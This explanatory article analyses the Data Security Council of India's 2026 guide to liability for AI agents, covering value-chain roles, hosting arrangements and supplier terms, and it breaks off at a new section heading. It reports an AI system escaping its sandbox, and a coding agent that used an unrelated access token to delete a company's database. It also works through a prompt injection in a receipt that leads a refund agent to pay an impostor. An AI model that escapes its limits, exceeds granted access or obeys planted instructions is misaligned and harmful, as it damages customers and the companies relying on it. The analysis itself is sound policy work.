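# The Data Security Council of India's 2026 guide to liability for agentic AI

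## What is the DSCI guide, and why was it written?

*AI Liability: Industry Guidance for Agentic AI* is a discussion paper on who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm in India. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, or to provide another remedy, for a harm or a breach. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, without a person approving each step. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body for data protection and cyber security, released the paper on 30 October 2026 for enterprises adopting AI agents.

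On its website, DSCI presents the guide as a practical, India-focused view of how to allocate responsibility. The guide takes legal doctrines that already bind Indian companies and applies them to systems whose parts come from several vendors. It proposes no new standards. According to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), the guide covers the domains of agentic AI, the impacts and risks these systems may create, and the factors that shape accountability. It also maps responsibility across the value chain, meaning all the organisations involved in putting an agent into use, from the company that uses it to the developer of the underlying model. This account rests on press reports and DSCI's short summary, not on the full text.

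One reported passage shows why DSCI thought companies needed the guide. AI enters a company through a browser, an assistant inside office software, a feature that a supplier adds to a program the company already has, or a model that the company buys. Only the purchased model is sure to be seen by someone who considers legal risk. A company can still be accountable for what an agent does even if it didn't notice the agent in its systems and so had no chance to prevent those actions.

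DSCI calls the guide a live discussion paper and plans to update it periodically with industry comment, according to a report by the news agency PTI in Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). DSCI's chief executive, Vinayak Godse, told the press that the aim was to move the conversation on AI governance and safety "from principle to practice". He also said that the framework has to stay adaptive because AI brings risks nobody is yet equipped to anticipate. These two aims conflict slightly, since a company drafting a three-year supply contract wants to refer to a fixed text, and the guide is subject to revision. If a contract does refer to the guide, it would help to name the version.

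### DSCI and its members

Nasscom, the trade association of India's information technology and business-process firms, set up DSCI. Its original plans for the body were more ambitious than what exists today. IAPP's *A Self-Regulatory Initiative in Data Security and Privacy Protection* (2007) describes a self-regulatory organisation that would set, monitor and enforce privacy and data protection standards for the Indian outsourcing industry. DSCI's *About us* page now describes a not-for-profit industry body and think tank that hopes to be a trusted adviser to the government, and does not mention enforcement.

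DSCI's membership matters because companies' interests diverge on liability. The sector counts in DSCI's *Become a Corporate Member* add up to about 540 organisations. Just over half are security companies (145), IT services firms (132) and a handful of business-process firms. Many of these would be integrators, the service providers that build, configure or run an agent for somebody else. Roughly three in ten members are energy, telecom, retail, health, pharmaceutical and aviation companies, the in-house Indian centres of multinationals, and 79 banks, insurers and other financial firms. Most of these would be user organisations, the companies that use an agent in their own operations. The remaining members fall under headings too vague to classify. No heading covers consumer groups or model providers, the companies that develop the AI models on which agents run.

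Integrators would rather their customers carried the risk of a failure, while those customers want to be able to recover their losses from the integrator. Neither group has much to gain from a heavy new statute. A guide that spreads responsibility along the value chain and relies on existing law is about what one would expect from DSCI, whose members include both groups. This is an inference from the membership, and it does not make the legal analysis wrong. But it suggests reading the guide most critically where it deals with customers, patients or bystanders harmed by an agent, because they are not represented at DSCI.

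DSCI does more than lobby for lighter rules. Nasscom advertises its advocacy of "business-friendly policies", and DSCI writes on its *Policy Advocacy* page of "innovation-friendly regulations" that support industry growth. The same page summarises DSCI's response to draft guidance from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, on managing the risks of AI models. DSCI complained of undefined terms and overlapping governance structures, as an industry body might. It also complained that safeguards such as kill-switches and incident reporting were weak, and that there were gaps in the accountability of outside vendors. The last complaint is close to the subject of the liability guide.

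The Reserve Bank submission also shows that DSCI comments on drafts that others have the power to adopt. In the past two years it has sent its views to the central bank, the securities regulator, the telecommunications department and the Supreme Court's committee on AI, all of which were free to ignore them. Parliament has given DSCI no power to make rules or impose penalties. An earlier DSCI template for company AI policies left each organisation to decide what to adopt, and disclaimed liability for any errors in the document. Business Standard's remark that the new guide "could go a long way in determining who bears responsibility" is therefore generous. The legal doctrines in the guide bind companies regardless of what DSCI writes, but its interpretation of them is not binding, and a company that follows a mistaken interpretation cannot use that as a defence.

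Industry guidance can still acquire some legal weight indirectly. Two companies can write parts of it into a contract, which makes those parts binding on them. A regulator can borrow from it. If a case depends on whether a company took reasonable care, a lawyer may cite the guide as evidence of what careful companies in the industry were doing at the time. It is uncertain how persuasive that evidence would be, particularly because the guide's own publisher describes it as open for discussion.

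Working from existing law also puts DSCI on one side of a debate about whether that law is ready for agents. The Indian government takes a similar approach. According to PIB, its press office, the committee that drafted the national AI governance guidelines had a mandate to draw on existing laws. Others are less confident. *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, lists liability first among five contested and unresolved issues, arguing that no settled framework exists for allocating responsibility across the value chain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, above all for model developers. If they are right, applying established doctrine to agents requires DSCI to choose between possible answers at some points, not just report the law.

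### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a customer of an online shop is locked out of her account and asks for help in a chat window. A chatbot tells her to go to a page, enter her email address and follow the link. In an example from Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a customer-support agent instead checks the status of the account, resets the password and sends the customer a follow-up message, all without a member of staff. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what to do, from agentic AI, which can attempt to do it.

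For the law, the important change is that an agent can carry out a bad decision, such as wrongly changing a password, before anyone has a chance to stop it. When a chatbot gives bad instructions, a person usually has to act on them before anything goes wrong, and that person might notice the mistake. The difference is one of degree, since people do come to harm by relying on what chatbots tell them. It also depends on what the company allows the agent to do. An agent that can only view accounts is much closer to a chatbot than one that can issue refunds.

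The shop will seldom have built all of this itself. A model provider supplies the model that interprets the customer's message and selects the next action. Another company's software framework turns that action into commands for tools, such as the customer database, an identity check and an email service, and each tool may have its own vendor. Much of the system runs on a cloud company's machines. An integrator connects the parts and writes the agent's instructions. The shop then decides which accounts the agent may access and when it must hand over to a human.

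Suppose the person in the chat window is an impostor, and the agent gives him access to the account. The model may have misjudged a suspicious message. The identity check may have passed a false document, or the integrator may have left a way around the check. Perhaps the shop gave the agent wider powers than the task needed. Several of these can be true at once, and each company has records of only its own part. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, found enough parties involved to give them a separate annex in a discussion paper on legal responsibility for agents, which a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community produced.

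### Three meanings of "who is liable?"

The impostor spends the store credit in the account and reads the customer's address and order history. The question "Who is liable?" can mean three things here, and the answers may be different companies.

The customer wants her money back. Private law determines who must compensate her, through the terms on which she dealt with the shop, consumer protection law, and the general duty not to injure others by carelessness. She needs to identify someone who owed her a duty and prove whatever the law requires against that party, but she has probably never heard of the integrator.

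A regulator may instead ask whether a company met its legal obligations, such as keeping personal data secure. A company that breaches them can face an order or a penalty even if no customer lost money. Penalties go to the state, so they do not compensate customers. The company with the statutory duty must answer to the regulator, even if another company's mistake caused the failure.

The next question is which company finally bears the loss. Suppose the shop refunds the customer 100,000 rupees and believes that the integrator's careless set-up caused the loss. The shop may have recourse, the right of a party that has paid for a harm to recover some or all of the money from another party. If their contract limits the integrator's share to 40,000 rupees, the shop pays the other 60,000. The customer keeps her refund either way, and a contract between two companies does not ordinarily reduce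 what either of them owes to someone outside it.

Who has to pay the customer first matters when one of the companies cannot pay. If the shop owes the refund and the integrator has gone bankrupt, the shop bears the loss. If the law instead required the customer to pursue whichever company was at fault, she would bear the loss, after paying for an investigation into systems she cannot access. A rule can therefore divide responsibility fairly among companies and still serve the injured person badly.

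IMDA avoids some of the confusion by limiting its paper to civil liability and private law, which covers compensation and recourse but not regulatory duties. The reported language of the DSCI guide is looser, with "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" used almost as synonyms. PTI gives the central question as who bears the consequences when an agent acts independently and something goes wrong. Those consequences could be a refund, a penalty or an unrecovered loss. DSCI warns that an enterprise may be accountable for an agent it did not know it had. The warning is sound for all three, but the enterprise should respond differently to each. A better contract with the supplier helps with recourse but does little to satisfy a regulator.

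### The months before the release

PTI linked the guide to rising concern about agents, and in particular to the escape of an OpenAI system from its sandbox in July 2026. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where developers can test software without affecting anything outside. If a system can escape, its mistakes during testing could cause harm outside the sandbox, and developers can no longer assume that they always decide where their systems act.

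By September the discussion in India had turned to regulation. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), published on 23 September, reported that recent incidents had renewed debate over whether India needed stronger binding oversight, independent testing and tougher safeguards for the most advanced systems. One of the incidents involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In October, Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) reported a similar debate in Europe, where incidents with agents had sharpened the dispute over who is responsible when a system causes harm, including during testing and before any commercial release. Calls for European liability legislation had also returned.

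In the autumn of 2026, Indian companies considering an AI agent had evidence that these systems could exceed their limits. Stricter rules were being publicly debated, but there was no date by which they might arrive. A guide to existing law was clearly useful to these companies. It was also useful to an industry body that would prefer existing law to prove sufficient, though nothing in the reports shows that this was DSCI's motive.

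It is unclear whether the July escape prompted the guide. The connection comes from press coverage, and the underlying concern has other sources. The Reserve Bank published its draft guidance on model risk on 24 June, before the escape, and DSCI's reply to the bank raised the accountability of vendors. The incident is also a poor example of the problem the guide addresses, which arises when enterprises adopt agents assembled from several suppliers' parts. When a system escapes its developer's own test environment, there may be no user organisation, integrator or supply contract, only the developer and whoever suffers the damage. Recourse is then hardly relevant, and the remaining issues are the third party's claim for compensation and which regulator, if any, has authority over the developer.

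## How does the guide divide responsibility among companies?

DSCI divides responsibility according to each company's role in putting an agent to work. Business Standard reports that responsibility lies with "five groups" but names six: organisations that use AI; integrators and other service providers; product companies, including startups; makers of tools and frameworks; and suppliers of cloud services and infrastructure, "besides the model providers". The wording suggests that DSCI counts five groups and treats model providers as a separate sixth, though the newspaper may have miscounted. If DSCI sets model providers apart, that matters because Rossini sees the main gaps in liability with them.

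### What each group controls and knows

The press reports list the groups but don't describe what DSCI expects of each, though one can infer a good deal from how companies build agents. For an online shop whose support agent resets passwords and issues refunds, the division would be roughly as follows.

| Group | What it controls | What it can know | Failures it is best placed to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
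| User organisation (the shop) | The agent's task, its access to accounts, refund limits, the point at which a member of staff takes over | What a mistake costs its customers; complaints | An agent with more power than its task needs; an agent that nobody watches |
| Service provider or integrator | The agent's instructions, the connections between parts, the tests before launch | How the parts behave together in this shop | A gap between two parts, such as a way around the identity check |
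| Product company or startup | The design, default settings and updates of a finished product | Faults that its other customers report | Unsafe default settings; an update that adds new powers without notice |
| Tool or framework provider | The commands an agent can send and the checks on them | How its component handles a wrong or repeated command | A refund tool that pays the same claim twice |
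| Cloud or infrastructure provider | Machines, storage, access keys, backup options | Logins, traffic and outages, but seldom the purpose of a command | Break-ins to its machines; deletion that nobody can reverse |
| Model provider | The model's training, its built-in safeguards, changes of version | Results of its own tests; patterns of misuse across many customers | A model that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message |

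A product company sells something that works largely as is, such as a support agent, so it can foresee most of the ways customers will use it. A tool or framework provider sells a component that does nothing until someone builds it into a system. The maker of a general email tool, for example, may not know that an agent is using it to send password links.

One company can also fill several of these roles. A large technology company may sell the cloud service, the model and the assistant inside the office software. A bank whose own engineers build its agent is both user organisation and integrator, so it has no outside integrator from which to recover a loss. Asking what a company did for a particular agent is more useful than asking which group it belongs to.

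The company that could prevent a failure often lacks the information to do so. For example, the model provider may know from testing how often the model follows hidden instructions, but not that a shop has connected the model to password resets. The shop knows how much damage a wrong reset can do but cannot inspect the model's training. A fair division of responsibility would have to require companies to pass on warnings, because otherwise each could truthfully say it didn't know about part of the risk.

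### How AI enters a company

According to DSCI, AI comes into a business through browser tools, copilots, software features and purchased models, and each raises its own liability question. The reports do not state these questions explicitly, but they are not hard to infer.

An employee may use an AI tool in a browser, on a free account, to fill in a supplier's forms. Because the employee accepted the terms of use, the company may have no contract with the tool's provider and little recourse. The company may also misjudge what the tool can see. Some agents work by reading the screen, and CeRAI warns that an agent may override the permission settings a user has chosen for a particular application.

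A copilot is an assistant that works alongside an employee inside a program, drafting a reply or proposing a change to a record. The employee's company usually has a contract with the supplier. It is hard to decide how much the employee's approval should count, because someone who accepts 200 suggestions a day is hardly reviewing each one, and the supplier designed the product to make suggestions quick to accept.

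Companies often receive generative features in enterprise software through an update, under a contract they may have signed years earlier for a program that did only what staff told it to do. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) says many businesses still use agents under such contracts, while vendors release agentic features faster than the contracts change. A company that builds its own agent from a purchased model and tools at least knows the agent exists, but it has taken on much of the integrator's work, and a supplier will cite that when something fails.

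DSCI's *AI Security, Privacy & Governance Policy Template* (2025) already contained a very similar list of routes. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of all AI models in use, with the purpose, data sources, risk assessment and compliance status of each. That is sensible advice, but a list of models could easily miss an agent inside a payroll program whose vendor never named the model. It would be better to list the agents, the accounts each can reach and the person who can switch each one off.

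Few Indian companies seem to have such a list. In a survey by Rubrik, a security company, only 26 per cent of Indian enterprises reported full visibility into the agents operating in their environments, according to Free Press Journal's *82% of Indian firms warn AI agents may outgrow cyber security controls*. This suggests that unidentified AI is common, though Rubrik sells products that address the problem, and companies without full visibility may still know about some of their agents.

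DSCI warns that a company may be accountable for AI it never identified. This follows from how many legal duties work. A company that promises to deliver goods breaks that promise if an AI agent cancels the order, even if its managers didn't know about the agent. A duty to keep personal data secure covers the data wherever staff send it. An employer can also be liable for what employees do in the course of their work, including with tools that nobody approved.

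Ignorance is a better defence to a negligence claim, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. If a vendor switched on an agent overnight without telling the company, a court could reasonably see that as a strong reason to move some or all of the loss to the vendor. The company would have a weaker defence if half the sales team had openly used a browser tool for a year, because it had every opportunity to find out. DSCI's warning is therefore a good reason to look for hidden agents, but it overstates the law if it means that a company is liable for every one of them.

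### What is a "decision space"?

The phrase "decision spaces" appears twice in the coverage of the guide, without a definition. In a passage on hosting quoted by Business Standard, DSCI writes that a company with "ownership over the decision spaces" loses its protection from liability. DSCI's chief executive, Vinayak Godse, uses the phrase differently, for something that companies lack and ought to have. He told the newspaper that organisations need "clear decision spaces" and instruments they can implement.

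The two uses are compatible if a decision space is a set of choices that a particular party is free to make. That party could be the agent, which may refund up to 2,000 rupees on its own but must pass anything larger to a member of staff. It could also be the company, which makes choices about the agent, such as where to set that limit. If the shop sets the limit, the difference doesn't matter, because the shop has chosen which decisions the agent may make.

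The difference does matter when a startup sells the shop an agent with a limit of 20,000 rupees that the shop cannot change. The shop chose to use the product and benefits from it, but the startup determined how much damage a single mistake could do. Which of them owns the decision space depends on whether "ownership" means running the agent, as the shop does, or setting its limits, as the startup did.

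A similar, older idea in law is the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent who performs it. Gabison and Xian (2025) use it to analyse AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Under this approach, one would ask what the company delegated and what limits it set. This works well for a shop that wrote its own limits, but less well for one that accepted a vendor's. Until DSCI defines its term, a contract would do better to avoid it and state who sets each limit, who can change it, and who can stop the agent.

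### The case against choosing one liable party

In the parts of the guide reported by the press, the central argument is that liability is not a choice between the organisation that uses an agent and a single "upstream" company, meaning one that supplies something the agent depends on. DSCI says such a choice would be legally flawed, technically inaccurate and commercially paralysing, and would erode the level playing field. The coverage quotes these conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

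The guide's legal argument correctly describes how courts handle negligence. A court looks at each defendant separately and asks whether that company owed the injured person a duty of care, whether it fell short, and whether its failure caused the harm. The integrator's carelessness does not excuse the shop's, and Indian courts can hold several wrongdoers liable for the same harm. But a legislature or regulator may choose to hold one party responsible, and an argument from existing private law cannot show that this choice is mistaken. India's data protection statute, for example, puts its main duties on the data fiduciary, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, even when a contractor does the processing.

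Indian law may also be less ready to spread responsibility than DSCI implies. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, 2026), a paper from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, finds that the law does not adequately recognise the various participants in the AI value chain. The committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines saw a similar gap and recommended defining the roles of developers, deployers and users and clarifying how the law will govern them, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In his paper for CeRAI four months later, Amlan Mohanty, the guidelines' lead writer, still described the allocation of responsibility as unsettled. If only some participants' duties are clear, an injured person will sue a company whose duty is clear. The result may be close to the either/or choice that DSCI rejects, even though no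 rule requires it.

The technical ground is the strongest of the four. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was a Cursor product running an Anthropic model. It hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume. A different model response, a better-guarded token or a confirmation step at the cloud provider might each have prevented the loss. Different companies controlled these steps.

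One industry leader told Mohanty that the harm from an agent depends on the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose a task takes an agent 20 steps, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that ruins the result. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A model provider that halves the error rate reduces this to just under 10 per cent. An integrator that redesigns the task to take 10 steps achieves almost the same reduction, so it would be arbitrary to call either company the cause of the remaining failures.

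Even two fixed categories may be too few for a value chain with many layers, a criticism that Chambers' *Agentic AI opportunities, risks and evolving legal frameworks* makes of "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act. But knowing who caused the harm does not settle who should pay. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless accident although the driver caused it, because the employer is easier to find and better able to bear the cost. A rule that makes one company pay for an agent's mistakes could be justified in the same way, even if that company was not the only cause.

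DSCI predicts that an either/or rule would be commercially paralysing. The reports mention no evidence for this, but there is a plausible mechanism. Suppose a model provider earns 50,000 rupees a year from the shop, and the shop's agent could cause losses of 5 million rupees. If the provider alone were liable, it would have to raise its price or forbid the use. It also can't easily tell the shop from a customer that only summarises meeting notes, so harmless users would pay more too. If the shop alone were liable, it might decide that the agent wasn't worth the risk, particularly if it couldn't check the model.

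A rule that names one company, however, is easy to plan for. The shop would know it must pay, so it could buy insurance and negotiate a contribution from its suppliers. If nobody knows how liability will be shared until a court decides, six companies may each have to insure against the same loss, and the uncertainty could discourage adoption. An either/or rule does the most commercial harm when the company it names cannot bargain, as when a small retailer accepts a global model provider's standard terms. That is a good reason to protect small buyers, but a weaker reason to reject every rule that initially holds one company liable.

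The argument about competition depends on the same inequality. If users carried all the liability, a large bank could absorb a loss that would close a small lender. If suppliers carried it all, a startup with ten employees would face the same claims as the cloud company whose machines it rents. National interest may also be a reason, since an Indian claimant can sue an Indian shop more easily than a foreign model provider, and a rule that held only the shop liable would leave the loss in India.

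Sharing liability does not by itself make competition fair, because a company that wants to prove its share was small needs detailed records, technical experts and lawyers, which large companies can more easily afford. DSCI's call for a "proportionate" approach resembles the national guidelines, which require a graded liability system proportionate to function and risk, according to the law firm JSA (2025). Company size is not a criterion, so a startup that performs a risky function would get no relief for being small. Perhaps it shouldn't, since the customer's loss is the same whoever caused it.

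### Does shared responsibility leave anyone to answer?

The customer whose account the impostor emptied might reasonably find this unhelpful, because knowing that liability is not an either/or choice doesn't tell her whom to sue. When she asks the shop for her money, the shop says the integrator set up the identity check. The integrator blames the model, and the model provider says its terms forbade using the model for identity decisions. Each company may be partly right.

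She might also distrust DSCI, since its members include many of the companies that would otherwise have to pay. If every company is partly responsible, no member has to pay for all of the harm, and legislators may feel less pressure to make one do so.

The best reply is that companies can divide a loss among themselves while the injured person claims from just one of them. The shop can refund her first and then claim against the integrator and the others. DSCI rejects making the user organisation the *only* liable party, which leaves open whether it should be the *first* to pay. A rule that made only one company liable could leave her worse off. If the law named the model provider and the provider had no assets in India, she would have no claim against the shop she dealt with.

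The idea of spreading responsibility did not begin with DSCI's guide. The government's published principles, which PIB reproduces, call for trust to be embedded across the value chain, from the technology to the institutions that supervise it. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that Singapore's working group, which included academics and government lawyers as well as industry, looked at the same problem and did not reach firm conclusions. That suggests the legal difficulty is real, even if DSCI's members stand to gain from spreading responsibility.

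The reply still depends on a company paying the customer first, whether voluntarily, under its contract with the customer, or by court order. Reports on DSCI's guide mention no rule requiring this, and without one the customer bears the cost until the companies resolve their disagreement.

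## Why does hosting a model change who is liable?

Hosting a model means running it on machines that may belong to a supplier or to the company that uses the agent. DSCI treats where a model is hosted as among the main facts that determine liability, along with who owns and controls the model. According to a passage quoted by Business Standard, a company's choice of host can spread liability along the value chain or leave most of it with the company.

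A company that takes more control of its AI to reduce its risk would carry more of the loss if something went wrong, which DSCI calls the central paradox of enterprise AI deployment. The company might run a model itself to keep customer data on its own machines, or to prevent a supplier from changing the model without warning. But once it controls both the infrastructure and the agent's decisions, it loses its "external liability shield", which seems to mean a supplier it could blame and perhaps sue. It would then probably be the party mainly responsible in law for what the agent does.

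### One refund agent, three hosting arrangements

Suppose the online shop owes a customer 30,000 rupees for a washing machine she returned. An impostor writes to the shop's refund agent in her name and attaches a receipt containing a hidden instruction to the model. The agent follows the instruction and sends the money to the impostor's bank account.

The shop could have bought this agent as a finished online service, which a product company runs and the shop adjusts through settings. It could have asked an integrator to build the agent around a model that runs on the model provider's machines and receives requests through an API, an interface between programs. Or it could have run the agent on its own servers with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Details vary by product, but control would usually be divided as follows.

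| | Finished online service | Model reached through an API | Open-weight model on the shop's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model? | The vendor, or the model provider behind it | The model provider; the shop can choose among the versions on offer | The shop |
| Who sees the logs? | The vendor; the shop sees what the product displays | The shop sees the agent's messages and actions; the provider sees requests to the model | The shop, if it keeps any |
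| Who can stop the agent? | The shop or the vendor | The shop; the provider can also cut off the model | The shop |
| Who can patch a fault? | The vendor; the shop can tighten the settings | The provider for the model; the shop or integrator for the rest | The shop or its integrator; the model's maker can publish a new version but cannot install it |
| What recourse does the shop have? | A claim under the vendor's contract | A small claim against the provider; a claim against the integrator | Almost none against the maker; a claim against any integrator |

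Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) shared responsibility model* advises customers to start with finished services, because these minimise the responsibility and expertise they must supply. This advice concerns the work of running the system, and a vendor can still leave its customer responsible for the consequences. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes how Microsoft divides responsibility for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Microsoft's platform supplies the monitoring, policy enforcement and audit tools. The customer configures them, decides what its agents may do, and is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but warns companies not to accept it as settled.

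The shop can reasonably reply to such a vendor that a refund product ought to ignore instructions in a receipt. To prove that this failure caused the theft, the shop needs records of what the model read and how it responded. Those records are on the vendor's machines, so a shop that buys a finished agent should secure a right to see them before anything goes wrong.

With an API, the shop has better records of its own, but the model can change without the shop's consent. Under a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically and notifies customers if an update materially reduces functionality. An update that made the model more likely to accept forged receipts might not count as a material reduction, and the shop might learn of it only from its losses. Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access without liability for the interruption, according to *Anthropic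 Commercial Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

Running a large model in-house takes more equipment than most shops own. The newsletter Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, without dealing with Moonshot. But the download is 1.56 terabytes, so a shop would need about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

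Many companies would therefore choose a smaller model or rent the machines, and renting means relying on a supplier again. Databricks, a data platform company, offers Moonshot's models to its customers under additional terms, so the host and the maker are different companies. A shop that uses this service has an open-weight model but very little of the control that DSCI associates with running one. DSCI's contrast between distributed and concentrated liability doesn't clearly cover this arrangement.

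### How much protection does a supplier give?

A customer's protection depends on the supplier's terms. OpenAI last updated its business terms on 1 December 2025, and ConductAtlas (2026) found only a header change in May. OpenAI does not guarantee that its services will meet a customer's requirements or "that defects will be corrected", as quoted by ConductAtlas. A customer can recover at most what it paid in the past twelve months, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Under that cap, a shop that paid 50,000 rupees in fees and lost 5 million could recover at most 1 per cent of its loss.

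Anthropic, too, makes no guarantee of quality, accuracy or fitness, according to ConductAtlas' *Services Provided As-Is Without Any Warranties*. New features may come with even less protection. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer beta features "as-is" and exclude them from any indemnity (a promise to cover specified losses). A shop that tests an experimental refund tool on real customers therefore takes most of the risk itself.

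The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, with some conditions for large businesses. Moonshot supplies the model and its outputs without any warranty and excludes its liability for all claims, including those in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). MiniMax, another AI developer, makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether its open-weight model is suitable. It excludes warranties except where the law requires them, an exception that Moonshot's licence lacks.

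A shop that moves from a rented model to a downloaded one therefore loses less than the paradox suggests. It could have recovered up to a year's fees from OpenAI, and it can recover nothing from Moonshot under the licence, though it paid Moonshot no fees. The greater loss is that nobody outside the shop is now responsible for watching for attacks on the model or repairing it. The protection DSCI describes is stronger when a vendor sells a finished agent on negotiated terms, which a large bank can probably get but a small retailer probably can't.

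The Kimi K3 licence requires a commercial product to display the model's name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Only customers of a very large shop would therefore know who made the model behind its agent without having to ask.

### When hosting and control come apart

Hosting is a rough proxy for control. If the shop switched from using Kimi K3 through an API to running the same version on its own servers, the forged receipt could still fool the model, and the shop would still decide how much the agent can refund and whether it can pay into a new bank account. A rule that refunds go only to the account used for the purchase would have prevented this theft under all three arrangements.

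A company can also host an agent it barely controls. If a startup installs the system on the shop's servers but keeps the only administrator password, the startup makes the decisions. A court that looked only at where the servers are would blame the wrong company. Proposals to base liability on control would need to treat hosting and administrator access separately.

Hosting a model does affect liability for negligence when it changes what a company could have done to prevent the harm. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that lawyers generally agreed a company falls short of reasonable care if its safeguards are insufficient, particularly within its own area of control. Microsoft builds safety systems into its hosted AI services to filter harmful inputs. A shop that runs its own model has to install such a filter itself, and if it didn't, a harmed customer can argue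 that the shop failed to take a precaution within its control. To that extent, DSCI is right that taking control increases a company's exposure.

But a downloaded model still reflects how its maker trained it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. Everyone who downloads the model gets the result of that decision, just as they would get the result of a careless one. Microsoft has published research on detecting backdoors in open-weight models, according to its *AI and agents*. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The shop would not have created the backdoor, but it may share the blame if a practical scanner exists and the shop never used it.

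Moonshot's licence does not settle what Moonshot owes the customer, because she never accepted it. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 and general negligence law would govern claims over unsafe AI products, and developers may be liable when their systems malfunction or lack safeguards. So a supplier can still be at fault even when the user organisation hosts the model itself.

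Her claim against Moonshot would still be difficult. She would have to show that the model was defective and that this defect, rather than the shop's missing filter or loose payment rule, caused the theft. It is unclear whether an Indian court would treat freely downloaded parameters as a product, and she would have to enforce any judgment against a company in China. The European Union is making some such claims easier. IMDA notes that the EU's new product liability rules do not require proof of fault and cover defective AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. However, those rules do not cover purely financial losses such as a missing refund.

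Her claim against the shop is much simpler, because it owes her 30,000 rupees for the washing machine she returned. Paying an impostor doesn't discharge that debt, whether the model ran on the shop's servers, the vendor's or OpenAI's. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, took a similar view of her country's law, stressing that consumer protection applies regardless of how a company provides a service, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. Hosting affects how much the shop can recover after paying this customer, but it doesn't change the shop's liability to her.

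DSCI's paradox could also encourage a bad decision if companies read it as advice to avoid control, because the total loss matters as much as the share a supplier will pay. Suppose the shop loses 300,000 rupees a year to ten such thefts with a rented model and recovers 50,000 from the provider, leaving a loss of 250,000. If running the model itself let the shop tighten its filters and cut the thefts to six, it would lose 180,000 and recover nothing, but it would still be 70,000 rupees better off before paying for servers. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the servers would cost far more than that saving, and a shop without skilled engineers might suffer more thefts.

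### The comparison with cloud computing

DSCI's argument resembles the shared-responsibility model that cloud companies use to explain security to customers. In Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, a company with its own data centre owns every layer of the system, and some responsibilities pass to Microsoft as the company moves to the cloud. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built around it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs the task is generally responsible for security.

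This is useful for planning the refund agent. Before launch, the shop and its suppliers can agree who maintains the input filter, who reviews the logs and who approves updates. Putting the agreement in writing will shorten any later dispute. But Microsoft's model covers only the division of security work. If a supplier neglects a task, its contract and the law determine whether it must pay for the harm, and its terms may limit the payment to a year's fees.

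The layers are also harder to separate when an agent fails. Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents distribute authority across a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. If a cloud customer leaves a database without a password, it is fairly obvious which layer failed. In the case of the stolen refund, the model followed an instruction in a receipt, the filter missed that instruction and the payment tool accepted a new bank account, yet each component may have worked as its maker described.

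Outsiders also have more influence over an agent than over an ordinary cloud server. A server's settings normally stay as the customer left them, but an agent's behaviour depends partly on what it reads, including messages from strangers. Microsoft recognises that user input strongly influences generative AI and recommends educating users about the risks. That is sensible for the shop's employees, but it doesn't stop an impostor from sending the agent misleading messages.

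SoftwareOne adds that shared responsibility works for the cloud because companies understand their part and can carry it out. Many are still learning what their part is with agents. A shop may sign a contract that makes it responsible for an agent's authority but have no one on staff who can test what that authority allows.

Vellante and Case want a model that establishes who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. Stopping an agent is hard because it can take thousands of steps before a person notices a problem. Cutting off the model halfway through a batch of refunds may leave some customers paid twice and others not at all. A model provider can withdraw the model within seconds but cannot reverse the payments, so the shop still has to ask its bank to recover them.

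## Is a company bound by what its AI agent agrees to?

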